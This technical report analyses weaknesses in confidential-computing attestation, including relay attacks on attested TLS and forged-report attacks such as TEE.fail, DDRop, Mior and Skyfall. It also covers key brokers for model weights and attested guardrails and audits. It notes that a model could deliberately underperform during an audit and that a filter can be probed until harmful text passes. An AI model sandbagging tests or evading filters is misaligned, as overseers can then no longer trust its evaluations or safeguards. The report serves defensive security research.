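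Sardar and colleagues also describe leaks that do not involve reading protected memory. An operator might create the key elsewhere and load it into the virtual machine, or a copied virtual machine might generate the same "random" key as the original. They point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poorly randomised numbers while reporting success. A predictable number could produce a predictable key, although they don't claim this happened in any attested TLS product.

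Both Meta and Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform for AI, create a new key for every connection and include the client's nonce in the attestation report. An attacker therefore can't use a key stolen from an earlier connection with a new report, and has to learn the new key during the handshake he wants to take over. Someone who can read protected memory that quickly could often read the prompt there too, in which case the relay gains him little.

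The flaw is more serious when an attacker can learn the key without controlling the TEE for long. Predictable random numbers would allow this, as would a single leak of a key that a server uses for weeks. In *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina), the developers of Cocos AI accept the finding but point out that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE. They concede that a system with several layers of defence should not rest on that one assumption.

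The model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity, and it leaves out handshakes that start from a secret the two sides already share. To show that relay remained possible, the group also started from a version of the protocol in which it had already fixed diversion. The results therefore do not measure how likely either attack is in a running service.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' responses

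The group reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of security flaws, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel processors. The entry covers only Cocos AI. The claim that Meta's service has the same weakness rests on the researchers' analysis of that service's published design.

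| Implementation | Response | Status in the September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February and planned a stronger binding | Not among those listed as still vulnerable |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Declared vulnerable in July | Archived |
| Privasys | Published advisories on 3 September | Moved to attestation after the handshake the next day |
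| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July | Still vulnerable |
| Meta Private Processing | Relies on a fresh nonce for each connection | Still vulnerable |

Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software runs confidential containers, acknowledged in its advisory that Contrast's remote attestation is vulnerable to relay attacks. Meta's October white paper still describes attestation during the handshake. It says that if an attacker steals a connection's private key and tries to direct phones to a machine without a TEE, the nonce prevents the attacker from replaying old reports. This defense works if the key was stolen before the handshake, but not if it leaks during the handshake.

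Meta also writes that defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors, and it excludes such collusion from its threat model. The formal analysis contradicts the claim that collusion is required. If the connection key leaks, an attacker can use a genuine report without help from AMD or Nvidia.

In his March message, Sardar noted that Trail of Bits had missed the relay attack and that Tjaden Hess had confirmed the review used no formal methods. A review of code and configuration can find a missing nonce or an unchecked certificate, as this one did. ProVerif checks every order of messages its model allows, but the model does not include Meta's server images, so ProVerif would not have found the flaws in them.

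The September draft lists 14 security advisories against attestation during the handshake, with severity scores reaching the highest category. That total overstates the evidence that the timing is at fault. Three of the entries record the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases. Another Cocos AI advisory concerns software that could accept a report with an empty binding field, which would be a mistake at any stage. The most severe advisory, from Edgeless Systems, concerns policies that failed to detect some substituted container images.

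### The dispute at the IETF

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. Sardar co-wrote a draft that places attestation after the handshake, so he is a party to the dispute as well as a researcher. A competing draft by Yaron Sheffer, Ionuț Mihalcea and three co-authors keeps attestation in the handshake.

Sheffer and Mihalcea had also worked on the earlier draft in the seventh row of the table, which its authors withdrew in July 2026. Their newer proposal uses a different binding. It allows a check before any application data flow and adds a way to attest again after the handshake, while the connection stays open. Miladinovic and colleagues write that dropping the early check would let some application data pass before attestation finished. They also value the draft's dedicated field for attestation data, because Cocos AI had put its nonce in a field meant for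 a website's name.

Sardar and colleagues reply that the new binding still contains no shared secret, so it doesn't prevent relay. They concede that the later check might prevent relay, but in that case they see no reason to keep the complicated early check. A client that needs only one check could run it immediately after the handshake.

The argument about complexity is strongest for connections that stay open, since the client has to ask for another report later anyway. It is weaker for Cocos AI, which opens a new connection for every command. The objection about the missing shared secret applies to both. An application that attests after the handshake can avoid the early exposure by sending nothing confidential until the check is complete, but its developers have to enforce that order themselves.

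Neither proposal was a finished standard in September 2026. The draft that calls early attestation harmful is an informational document that expires in March 2027, and anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF. The formal analysis behind it passed peer review at ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference.

### What the flaw means for a key broker

A key broker that sends a model's key over an attested TLS connection faces the same risk as the phone. It checks that the report describes an approved virtual machine on an approved chip, then sends the key through the connection. If the connection ends somewhere other than that virtual machine, the broker has given the key to an attacker even though every condition in its key-release policy was met.

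Relaying a connection can do much more damage when it carries a model key than when it carries a prompt. Suppose an attacker relays one of 10,000 connections. If each carries a different user's prompt, he reads one prompt, but if a broker sends the same model key over all of them, he gets the key to every copy of the weights encrypted with it.

A list of approved chips does not prevent this, because the relayed report comes from a chip on the list. The list does help against diversion to a machine the attacker owns, if the broker can reliably learn which chips belong on it. Participants in the IETF working group have asked where a relying party would get the chips' identifiers.

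The broker can guard against relay attacks by completing the handshake first and then requesting a report that contains both its nonce and an exporter value from that connection. It computes the exporter value on its own side and sends the model key only if the value in the report matches. The broker must send the key over the same connection, because a new one would have different secrets and need a new report.

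The broker can also encrypt the model key to a second public key that the report covers, so that an attacker who holds only the TLS key gets ciphertext. This adds little protection if the attacker can read all of the memory that holds both private keys, but it helps when only the TLS key leaks, for example because an operator created it outside the TEE.

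## Attacks that forge the proof

A relay attack misuses an accurate report about another machine. Researchers have also produced false reports, which carry a genuine signature but describe software the machine isn't running. They did this with TEE.fail in October 2025, DDRop in September 2026 and Mior in November 2026. Skyfall, which appeared in the same week as Mior, leaves the report accurate but extracts secrets from the virtual machine that the report describes.

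TEE.fail and DDRop require the attacker to fit a device, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their designs. Mior and Skyfall require control of the host's software. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile host, so AMD is fixing both.

### Copying Intel's key with TEE.fail

A processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before writing it to memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed this encrypted traffic on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. They found that the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats at that address.

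Suppose the processor used a toy cipher that encrypts a value m as c = (7m + 12) mod 101, where 12 represents the secret key and the address. The value 5 would always become 47, and 9 would always become 75. Someone who learned once that 47 stands for 5 could recognise every later 5 at that address without knowing the key. If the processor also added a counter n that rose with each write, for example with c = (7m + 12 + 30n) mod 101, the value 5 would appear as 77 on the first write and as 6 on the second.

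Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped the stronger protection on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory. AI services need the larger amount, since the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone can take up 15 gigabytes.

The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and consider the attack within a hobbyist's reach.

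On Intel's servers, SGX and TDX both depend on one small SGX program that holds the platform's certification key, the private key behind the PCK certificate. The researchers recovered this key from a fully patched machine, which Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate". They could then certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign SGX or TDX reports with any measurements, on any computer.

AMD's Zen 5 servers have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't hide memory traffic from an interposer. On such a server, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. These were a program's keys, not the key AMD's chip uses to sign reports. They still matter to a key broker, because a server that proves its identity in a TLS handshake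 uses this kind of key, and a leaked one makes a relay attack possible.

An attacker may be able to obtain a shared key by compromising one machine, without forging a proof. Secret Network, a blockchain system that uses SGX to keep users' data private, gives all its validators the same master key. Researchers obtained that key by reading a private key from a single node's memory. A broker that sends the same model key to every server creates the same weakness, because an attacker needs to compromise only the least protected server to get it.

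WireTap and Battering RAM, earlier attacks in the same group, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM broke both SGX and SEV-SNP with a low-cost device.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and treats memory bus interposition attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation because AMD also considers these attacks out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

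### Why Nvidia's GPU attestation failed too

An Nvidia GPU signs its report with its own key, which TEE.fail did not extract. Chuang and colleagues still passed Nvidia's attestation while running workloads with no protection, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They attacked two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built on dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers under TDX.

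The attack used a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. Only the CPU report shows that approved software collected the GPU report on the right machine, so an attacker who can forge the CPU report can pair it with a GPU report from elsewhere.

Under the earlier seven-condition key-release policy, an equivalent forgery on an Intel server would satisfy the three conditions on the virtual machine, and a borrowed GPU report would satisfy the other four. The product would be 1, so the broker would release the key. Stricter GPU checks would not prevent this, because the GPU's firmware, confidential mode and debugging settings would all be correct.

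### Reporting a trusted measurement with DDRop

Encryption keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that the data are current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this gap with a device that drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and can't detect that the newer data never arrived.

SEV-SNP and TDX have rules that stop a hostile hypervisor from putting old data back. An interposer avoids those rules because it acts after the data have left the processor.

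On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine with software of their choice, then replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted workload. The processor signed a report containing the false value. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack does not copy a key. The chip, its certificate and the signature are all genuine.

TDX keeps this measurement in encrypted memory, although Intel calls its location a register. The rule that software can only extend a register therefore no longer protects it. In the first toy example, an attacker with DDRop could write the approved value, 24, directly instead of finding measurements that lead to it.

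De Meulemeester and colleagues also switched on debugging in someone else's virtual machine, which let the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They could then restore the original settings, so the virtual machine kept running with an unchanged attestation status.

Intel's stronger memory mode, called cryptographic integrity, prevents this second attack by detecting changes that cross from one virtual machine's encryption key to another's. It doesn't prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker's virtual machine and the record of its measurement use the same key.

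The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and then works entirely through software, which also requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed the memory down, while DDRop runs at full speed.

The attack affects TDX, SGX on servers and SEV-SNP wherever they use DDR5 memory. The researchers demonstrated the forged report only on TDX, though they could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD. They told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already placed physical interposers out of scope. AMD did so in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to an earlier attack by some of the same researchers.

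### Mior and Skyfall on AMD servers

An attacker can carry out Mior without physical access to the server. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and the BIOS as hostile, so the makers' objection to physical attacks doesn't apply here.

SEV-SNP uses a table to record who owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor is supposed to fill in this table completely before any confidential virtual machine starts. *Mior* (2026), a paper from ETH Zurich, showed how to make start-up finish without errors while part of the table remained unset. The hypervisor could then change the protections that the table enforces.

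According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers turned on debugging in a confidential virtual machine and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's security processor signed reports containing that measurement. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. The researchers used one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable but had no way to test them.

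Mior is the latest of several attacks on the same part of SEV-SNP. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the table on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. In April 2026, Fabricked forged reports by changing how the processor routes data during start-up (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD's fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which uses a different flaw. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another attack, in which a hypervisor makes the security processor read out-of-date memory. These findings suggest that a broker should expect more flaws of this kind after the current patches.

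Severity scores can understate these flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw behind Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and notes that the attacker needs administrative privileges. That requirement rules out most attackers on an ordinary server, but a confidential virtual machine is designed to keep out the administrator. A model owner who installs updates in order of their scores could therefore delay the most relevant one.

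*Skyfall*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that needs control of the hypervisor but not of the BIOS. It works because the processor does not guarantee that it will clear a virtual machine's data from its internal cache before other software can detect the data. The attack builds on a group of AMD flaws that became public in July 2025, and shows that AMD's earlier fixes left gaps. It exposed data from confidential virtual machines, decrypted microcode, and the memory of a highly privileged processor mode.

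The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. Key brokers commonly release this kind of secret after a successful check. To simplify the test, the team changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to reach that moment by running the machine in very small steps, and a technique for doing this already exists.

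AMD lists new SEV firmware against Mior and new microcode against Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. Server makers need platform firmware that AMD scheduled for November for Skyfall and December for Mior, with fixes for embedded processors to follow. Operators have to get the resulting BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, which can add a further delay.

### What the key broker sees

Suppose a broker checks the signature and certificates, the freshness of the nonce, the measurement, the debugging setting, the firmware version, and whether the chip is on the model owner's list. Suppose also that the attacker targets a server vulnerable to the relevant attack.

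| Check | TEE.fail on Intel | DDRop on TDX | Mior on AMD | Skyfall on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Pass, with a copied key | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fresh nonce | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approved measurement | Pass, but false | Pass, but false | Pass, but false | Pass, and true |
| Debugging off | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Patched firmware | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the policy requires the fix | Fail, if the policy requires the fix |
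| Chip on the owner's list | Depends on where the key came from | Depends on the server | Depends on the server | Depends on the server |

With TEE.fail, DDRop or Mior, the broker encrypts the model key to a public key that the attacker chose. With Skyfall, the broker sends the key to the right virtual machine, and the attacker steals it from that machine. In all four cases, the broker's records show an ordinary, successful release.

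A broker might detect a copied key by counting the requests made under each server's identity. The certificate behind a TEE.fail forgery identifies the server the key came from. If that server should run one copy of the model and the broker receives requests for three, someone may be using its identity elsewhere. EnclaveX's broker applies a similar rule when it refuses a second machine with the same identity. The rule doesn't catch an attacker who waits for the real server to restart and sends a single request in its place.

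### What a minimum firmware version can exclude

A broker can refuse every machine that lacks the fix for Mior or Skyfall. A machine with old firmware can't sign with a patched version's key, so the owner only has to know which versions to require.

AMD publishes these minimum values for many flaws, and its May 2026 bulletin includes a column of them for SEV-SNP attestation (AMD, 2026). For one flaw on EPYC 7003 processors, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 0x1D (29 in decimal) as the minimum for the SEV-SNP component. A server that reports 28 fails the check, and it can legitimately report 29 only after installing the update.

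The broker has to compare each component separately. If a policy required at least version 29 of the SEV firmware and version 220 of the microcode, a server with versions 30 and 219 would fail, even though its firmware is newer than necessary. AMD's first fix for Mior is in the SEV firmware and its first fix for Skyfall is in the microcode, so a policy that checked only one component would still admit servers vulnerable to the attack fixed in the other.

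Some fixes also have a separate bit that a verifier can use to confirm that the protection is active on the machine. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists "Platform Info Bit=5" beside the firmware for several processors.

Requiring a minimum version doesn't rule out TEE.fail or DDRop. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a fully patched machine, and no later version changes how its memory encryption works. An attacker who extracted the secret fused into an AMD chip could also defeat a version rule by deriving the signing key for every firmware version, including those AMD released after the theft.

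Raising the minimum also takes honest servers out of service. An owner who required complete platform updates as soon as Mior became public in November would have had to wait for firmware that AMD had scheduled for December. The owner could instead have accepted unpatched machines for a few weeks, or refused only new requests and kept running the servers that already had the key, which is safe only if nobody has attacked them in the meantime.

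The minimum also has to rise as new flaws are found. In *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, Kovacs (2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in the November advisories from Intel and AMD, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the fixes were still pending. OpenPcc's prototype client accepts machines that Intel rates "OutOfDate", so servers with known flaws would pass indefinitely.

### Does physical access count?

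Intel and AMD don't claim that their server designs withstand someone who opens the machine. AMD's SEV-SNP paper listed tampering with the memory bus as out of scope years before TEE.fail, and neither company changed its claims after the attacks. Customers who relied on their servers for that protection misunderstood what they had bought.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier describes how TEEs separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. If the security guarantee excludes physical attacks, it is narrower than this usual purpose suggests, because the party that runs the chip must also secure it, at least against its own technicians.

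AMD has not applied the exclusion consistently. It classed the flaw in its SEV firmware as a physical attack outside its threat model, but still released a fix as an extra layer of defence. SecurityWeek reported that AMD also released firmware against BadRAM, an earlier attack that used altered memory modules. BadRAM could sometimes work through software alone, because some memory makers left the modules' settings unlocked. AMD's choices seem to depend partly on whether firmware can solve the problem, and firmware can't fix TEE.fail.

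#### A guarded data centre

In a guarded data centre, the makers' position is reasonable for an owner who mainly fears outside intruders. A hacker who takes over the hypervisor can't install an interposer, and a burglar who installs one gains little without control of the hypervisor and BIOS. An operator can make an inside attack harder by not giving any one employee both kinds of access.

The owner's position is weaker if they want protection from the cloud company itself, which controls both the racks and the software. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list dishonest contractors, devices planted during delivery and access compelled by the authorities as threats. Since DDRop needs only one short visit to the machine, guards would have to supervise every repair and inspect the machine afterwards.

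Guards at a data centre can't protect the key if the broker accepts any genuine chip, because an attacker can use their own server. Chuang and colleagues found this gap in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a valid attestation report, wherever the machine is. A broker for model weights has the same gap unless it can distinguish its data centre's servers from all others.

#### A server in a customer's hands

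An assurance that excludes physical access protects much less when the customer holds the server, as in Nvidia's reference design and the Gemini service, because the most important attacker is then the customer, who has that access.

The owner's list of approved chips doesn't help either, because the chip in the customer's server is on it. Evidence of location would only confirm that the server is in the customer's building. Forged reports could also pass repeated attestation, so a timer like Google's might not stop a customer who had copied the weights and kept the original service running.

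Attestation can still protect the weights from the customer's ordinary administrators and from intruders without physical access. The owner needs other protection against the customer as an organisation, such as a contract with inspections or the kind of sealed enclosure that Trail of Bits recommended to Meta. RAND addresses the same concern by requiring that a TEE resist physical attacks at security level 4. Until hardware does, the owner's surest protection is to keep its most valuable models off such servers.

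### Revocation and better hardware

A chip maker can revoke the certificate of a copied key, and every verifier with an up-to-date revocation list will then reject the key. But the maker first has to learn which key was copied, and criminals, unlike researchers, have no reason to report a theft. Even after Intel revokes a certificate, a verifier with a cached list can keep accepting the key for up to 30 days.

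Revocation is a poor defense against DDRop because the processor's key is still secret and the attacker can move the device to another server. Intel could revoke every processor of an affected generation, which would give the model's owner certainty, but this would also block all the servers run by honest operators and leave almost no machines to run the model on.

Processors could prevent DDRop from forging measurements by keeping them in registers on the chip instead of in memory, so that an interposer could not change them. A SHA-384 measurement takes 48 bytes, and each TDX virtual machine has at least five (the launch measurement and four run-time registers). A server with 100 virtual machines would need at least 100 × 5 × 48 = 24,000 bytes, a small amount for a modern processor. The chip would also have to protect the debugging setting and the tables that control access to memory.

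Such registers would not stop TEE.fail, which reads secrets instead of replacing measurements. Stopping it requires memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time the same value is written, and preferably a freshness check. Chuang and colleagues say that providing both for a terabyte of memory needs more research. Owners can't add either protection to existing servers.

### Evidence of location and independent roots

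After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to check where a machine is before trusting its attestation reports. *Proof of Cloud* proposes evidence of location for confidential virtual machines in data centres. A stricter version accepts only named processors whose location someone has confirmed. Apple's hardware ledger for Google's cloud serves a similar purpose.

These checks stop an attacker who extracts a key from a server kept at home, because that server isn't on the list. An insider could still extract a key from a listed server and use it elsewhere, unless the evidence of location comes with its own fresh proof. Somebody also has to confirm that each machine is where it should be. If the cloud company does this, the model owner must again trust the company, though for a narrower claim than before.

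A second root of trust can limit the damage if it attests to the same facts as the first. An Nvidia GPU doesn't do this for a CPU. A separate security chip that measures the host's BIOS would be more useful against Mior. The researchers modified the BIOS for their tests, so a broker that compared the chip's measurement with an approved value could have refused the server even before AMD released a fix.

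To defend against TEE.fail, the second report must be bound to the same request and machine as the first. Otherwise an attacker could get it from an honest server, as Chuang and colleagues did with the GPU report. A chip that measures only firmware may also fail to detect an interposer, because an interposer doesn't alter firmware.

The second root can also have flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a weakness, with a severity of 8.3 out of 10, in the code on which makers base their TPMs. A local attacker with high privileges could use it to falsify TPM attestation keys. TPMs from different companies might share this code, so an owner looking for independent roots has to check where the designs came from as well as who sells the chips.

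### Replacing the root

In October 2026, Intel announced that it would retire SGX, the older technology on which TDX attestation depends. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Diamond Rapids will be the last Xeon generation to support SGX. Intel will maintain existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. The company attributes the decision to customers' preference for protecting whole virtual machines and doesn't cite security flaws.

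Today, a small SGX program signs the reports of TDX virtual machines, and another holds the key that TEE.fail exposed. Processors without SGX will need something else to do both jobs. Intel plans "enhanced attestation mechanisms" for TDX but has given no date. A replacement will remove the weakness that TEE.fail exploited only if it keeps its key where an interposer can't observe it, for example in a separate security processor with its own memory.

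Old and new processors will be in use together for years. A broker that accepts both is still exposed to attacks on the old ones, because an attacker can choose which kind of report to forge. An owner who wants the full benefit of a new root will eventually have to stop releasing keys to processors that rely on the old one.

Intel also plans to add post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Current attestation reports use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). Intel signs its quotes with the P-256 curve, and AMD's processors use P-384. AMD's root and intermediate keys, which certify its processors, use 4,096-bit RSA.

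An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA or RSA private key from the public key in a certificate, then forge attestation reports without physical access to a server. Breaking AMD's root key would be worse than breaking one processor's key, because the attacker could then certify processors that don't exist.

Replacing the signature algorithm would mean changing the report format, the certificates, every verifier and the code that creates the chip's signing key. AMD's report reserves 512 bytes for its signature, of which a P-384 signature needs 96. Signatures from ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, need at least 2,420 bytes.

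Upgrading the encryption that delivers the model key is in one respect more urgent than upgrading the signatures. A hostile host can record the encrypted key today, and if the broker used a method that a quantum computer can break, the host could later recover the key and decrypt its stored copy of the weights. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it, so a broker can protect itself by switching signature algorithms before an attack becomes possible. Intel has not announced when post-quantum TDX will arrive, but a broker and a virtual machine can already use post-quantum encryption for the key they exchange.

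## Proving that an AI agent runs its guardrail

Developers often tell users that an AI agent runs a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe answers or actions. A user who reaches the agent through a website or messaging app can't confirm this, because the answers could look the same even if the developer had misconfigured the filter or switched it off. Publishing the whole agent would let outsiders check, but developers often want to keep its system prompt and other instructions secret.

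*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to show that an answer passed through a stated public filter, while keeping the agent private. The relying party is the user, who receives the attestation report with the answer. The design doesn't hide the conversation from the developer, who usually relays messages between the user and the agent anyway.

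### From measured code to a signed answer

An open-source wrapper program contains the filter and handles the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.

1. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper, including the filter's code and settings.
2. The developer loads the agent into the wrapper as a secret input, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. The user sends a question. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the filter to its intermediate steps and its answer.
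4. The wrapper computes d = H(question || answer) and requests a report that contains d.
5. The user receives the answer and the report, checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published wrapper, and recomputes d.

The measurement changes if the developer edits the filter, and d no longer matches if they edit the answer afterwards. The user does not need an outside auditor to watch the developer, although someone still has to read the wrapper's code.

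When the filter is public and checks only the final answer, the user could run it on that answer themselves. Attestation adds more when the filter also checks tool calls and other steps that the user never sees.

### The OpenClaw prototype

Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and post messages for its owner, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran OpenClaw in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's TEE, whose root of trust is Amazon's own certificate. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a small proxy server that applied the filter.

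The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, labels messages as safe or unsafe and was tested on examples from the ToxicChat dataset. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web. It was tested on questions from FacTool-KBQA.

| Step | With the proof | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
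| Generating an answer (ToxicChat) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Generating an answer (FacTool-KBQA) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing the report | 98 ms | – | – |
| Checking the report | 5 ms | – | – |

A ToxicChat answer took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and a fact-checked answer took 22.9 seconds instead of 17.9. The average increase was 34%, mostly from encryption and network proxies in the enclave rather than from attestation.

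The server cost 18.5 times as much, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the enclave keeps its entire system in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8.

Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering by changing a line of the filter in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. These trials show that the checks work as designed, but none involved trying to get a harmful answer past an intact filter.

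The team also deployed the agent as a Telegram bot, which users can ask to attest an answer. In one example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. This version hashes only the answer, not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a signed answer to one question as the reply to another. This would work best with short answers such as "Yes, that is safe."

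### A filter that ran may not have worked

Jin and colleagues warn against treating or advertising their proof as a proof of safety, because filters make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it labelled unsafe were safe. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual answers. The proof would be equally valid for the answers these filters misjudged.

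A malicious developer can exploit such errors. Because the filter is public, the developer can privately test harmful messages against it until one passes. If each of three rewordings had an independent 46% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.54^3 = 84%. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has learned to get around the filter. The agent could mislead its users with false advice and still present a valid proof.

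The agent might also attack the wrapper from inside. It is loaded after the measurement, so it may be able to bypass the filter if the wrapper lets it run arbitrary commands in the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, not executable code. They also want researchers to establish which open-source filters count as good practice, since most users will not evaluate a filter themselves.

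### Four claims about one answer

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a new crypto token is a safe place for savings, and the agent answers "Yes" with a valid proof. The user might draw four conclusions.

| Claim | Can attestation support it? | Does the prototype? |
|---|---|---|
| This program ran | Yes, through its measurement | Yes |
| It used these weights | Yes, if the measured program hashes the weights it loads | No, because outside services run the models |
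| It processed this input | Yes, if the report covers a hash of the input | Yes in the main protocol, no in the Telegram version |
| The answer is safe | No | No |

The second claim fails in the prototype because both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard run outside the enclave. The wrapper's code shows which services it calls, and the wrapper can check their certificates to confirm that it has reached them. But the user must still trust each service to run the model it advertises. This includes the filter, since the enclave proves that the wrapper requested a verdict and acted on it, but another company's server produced that verdict.

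Extra measurements would not establish the fourth claim, because the hash of a bad answer is as valid as the hash of a good one. Evidence about safety has to come from testing the filter and the model.

### Attesting a benchmark result

Test results help users only if they come from the model that is answering them. Developers don't want to give auditors their weights, and auditors don't want to give developers the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them. *Attestable Audits* describes a TEE that receives both the weights and the questions without revealing either.

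The developer checks the TEE's attestation report before sending the encrypted weights, and the auditor does the same before sending the secret test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and outputs a single overall score. A second report, which is added to a transparency log, ties this score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

After the audit, a server can load the model to answer users only if the model's hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a report that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

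The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs alone in a Nitro Enclave, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It stored the model's weights in 4-bit form to save memory. The comparison model had 16-bit weights and ran on an ordinary GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
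| Similarity to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by its own prices that ratio is for a CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is 48 times that of the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs often lose only a few percent of performance in confidential mode, which suggests that the same audit would now cost far less.

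The score is an average over the test questions. A model with 2.4% toxic outputs can still give a toxic answer after the audit, and the report will correctly link that answer to the audited model. The report also can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed during the test.

Auditors who don't want to rely on one chip maker can repeat the test on several makers' TEEs, so that each reader can choose which result to trust. But every machine receives the weights and the questions, so a single broken TEE would leak them.

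### Attesting a grant evaluation

The third design concerns a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. If applicants know the scoring rules in detail, they can tailor their proposals to the model instead of improving their science. If the process is entirely secret, a rejected applicant can't find out whether the agency applied the rules it had adopted. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes keeping the rules secret and attesting that the agency used them.

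1. The agency hashes the original file. Its software then removes hidden text and metadata, records anything suspicious, such as an invisible instruction to award the maximum score, and hashes the cleaned text.
2. A TEE measures the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template. An outside verifier compares these measurements with hashes that the agency signed and published when it adopted the policy.
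3. The model scores the cleaned text inside the TEE.
4. The TEE signs a bundle containing both hashes, the measurements, the scores and a timestamp.

An appeals board can use the bundle to check that the approved model and rules produced these scores for this proposal, and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. A panel of people still makes the funding decision.

The input claim is the weakest part of the design because the cleaning takes place outside the TEE. An agency that wanted to reject a proposal could delete a strong paragraph during cleaning. The auditor would detect this by cleaning the original file again and comparing the hashes, which works only if the cleaning software always gives the same result for the same file. The design also has no rule against scoring a proposal several times and keeping only the bundle with the preferred result. Since a model's scores can vary between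 runs, an auditor would need to know how many times the proposal was scored.

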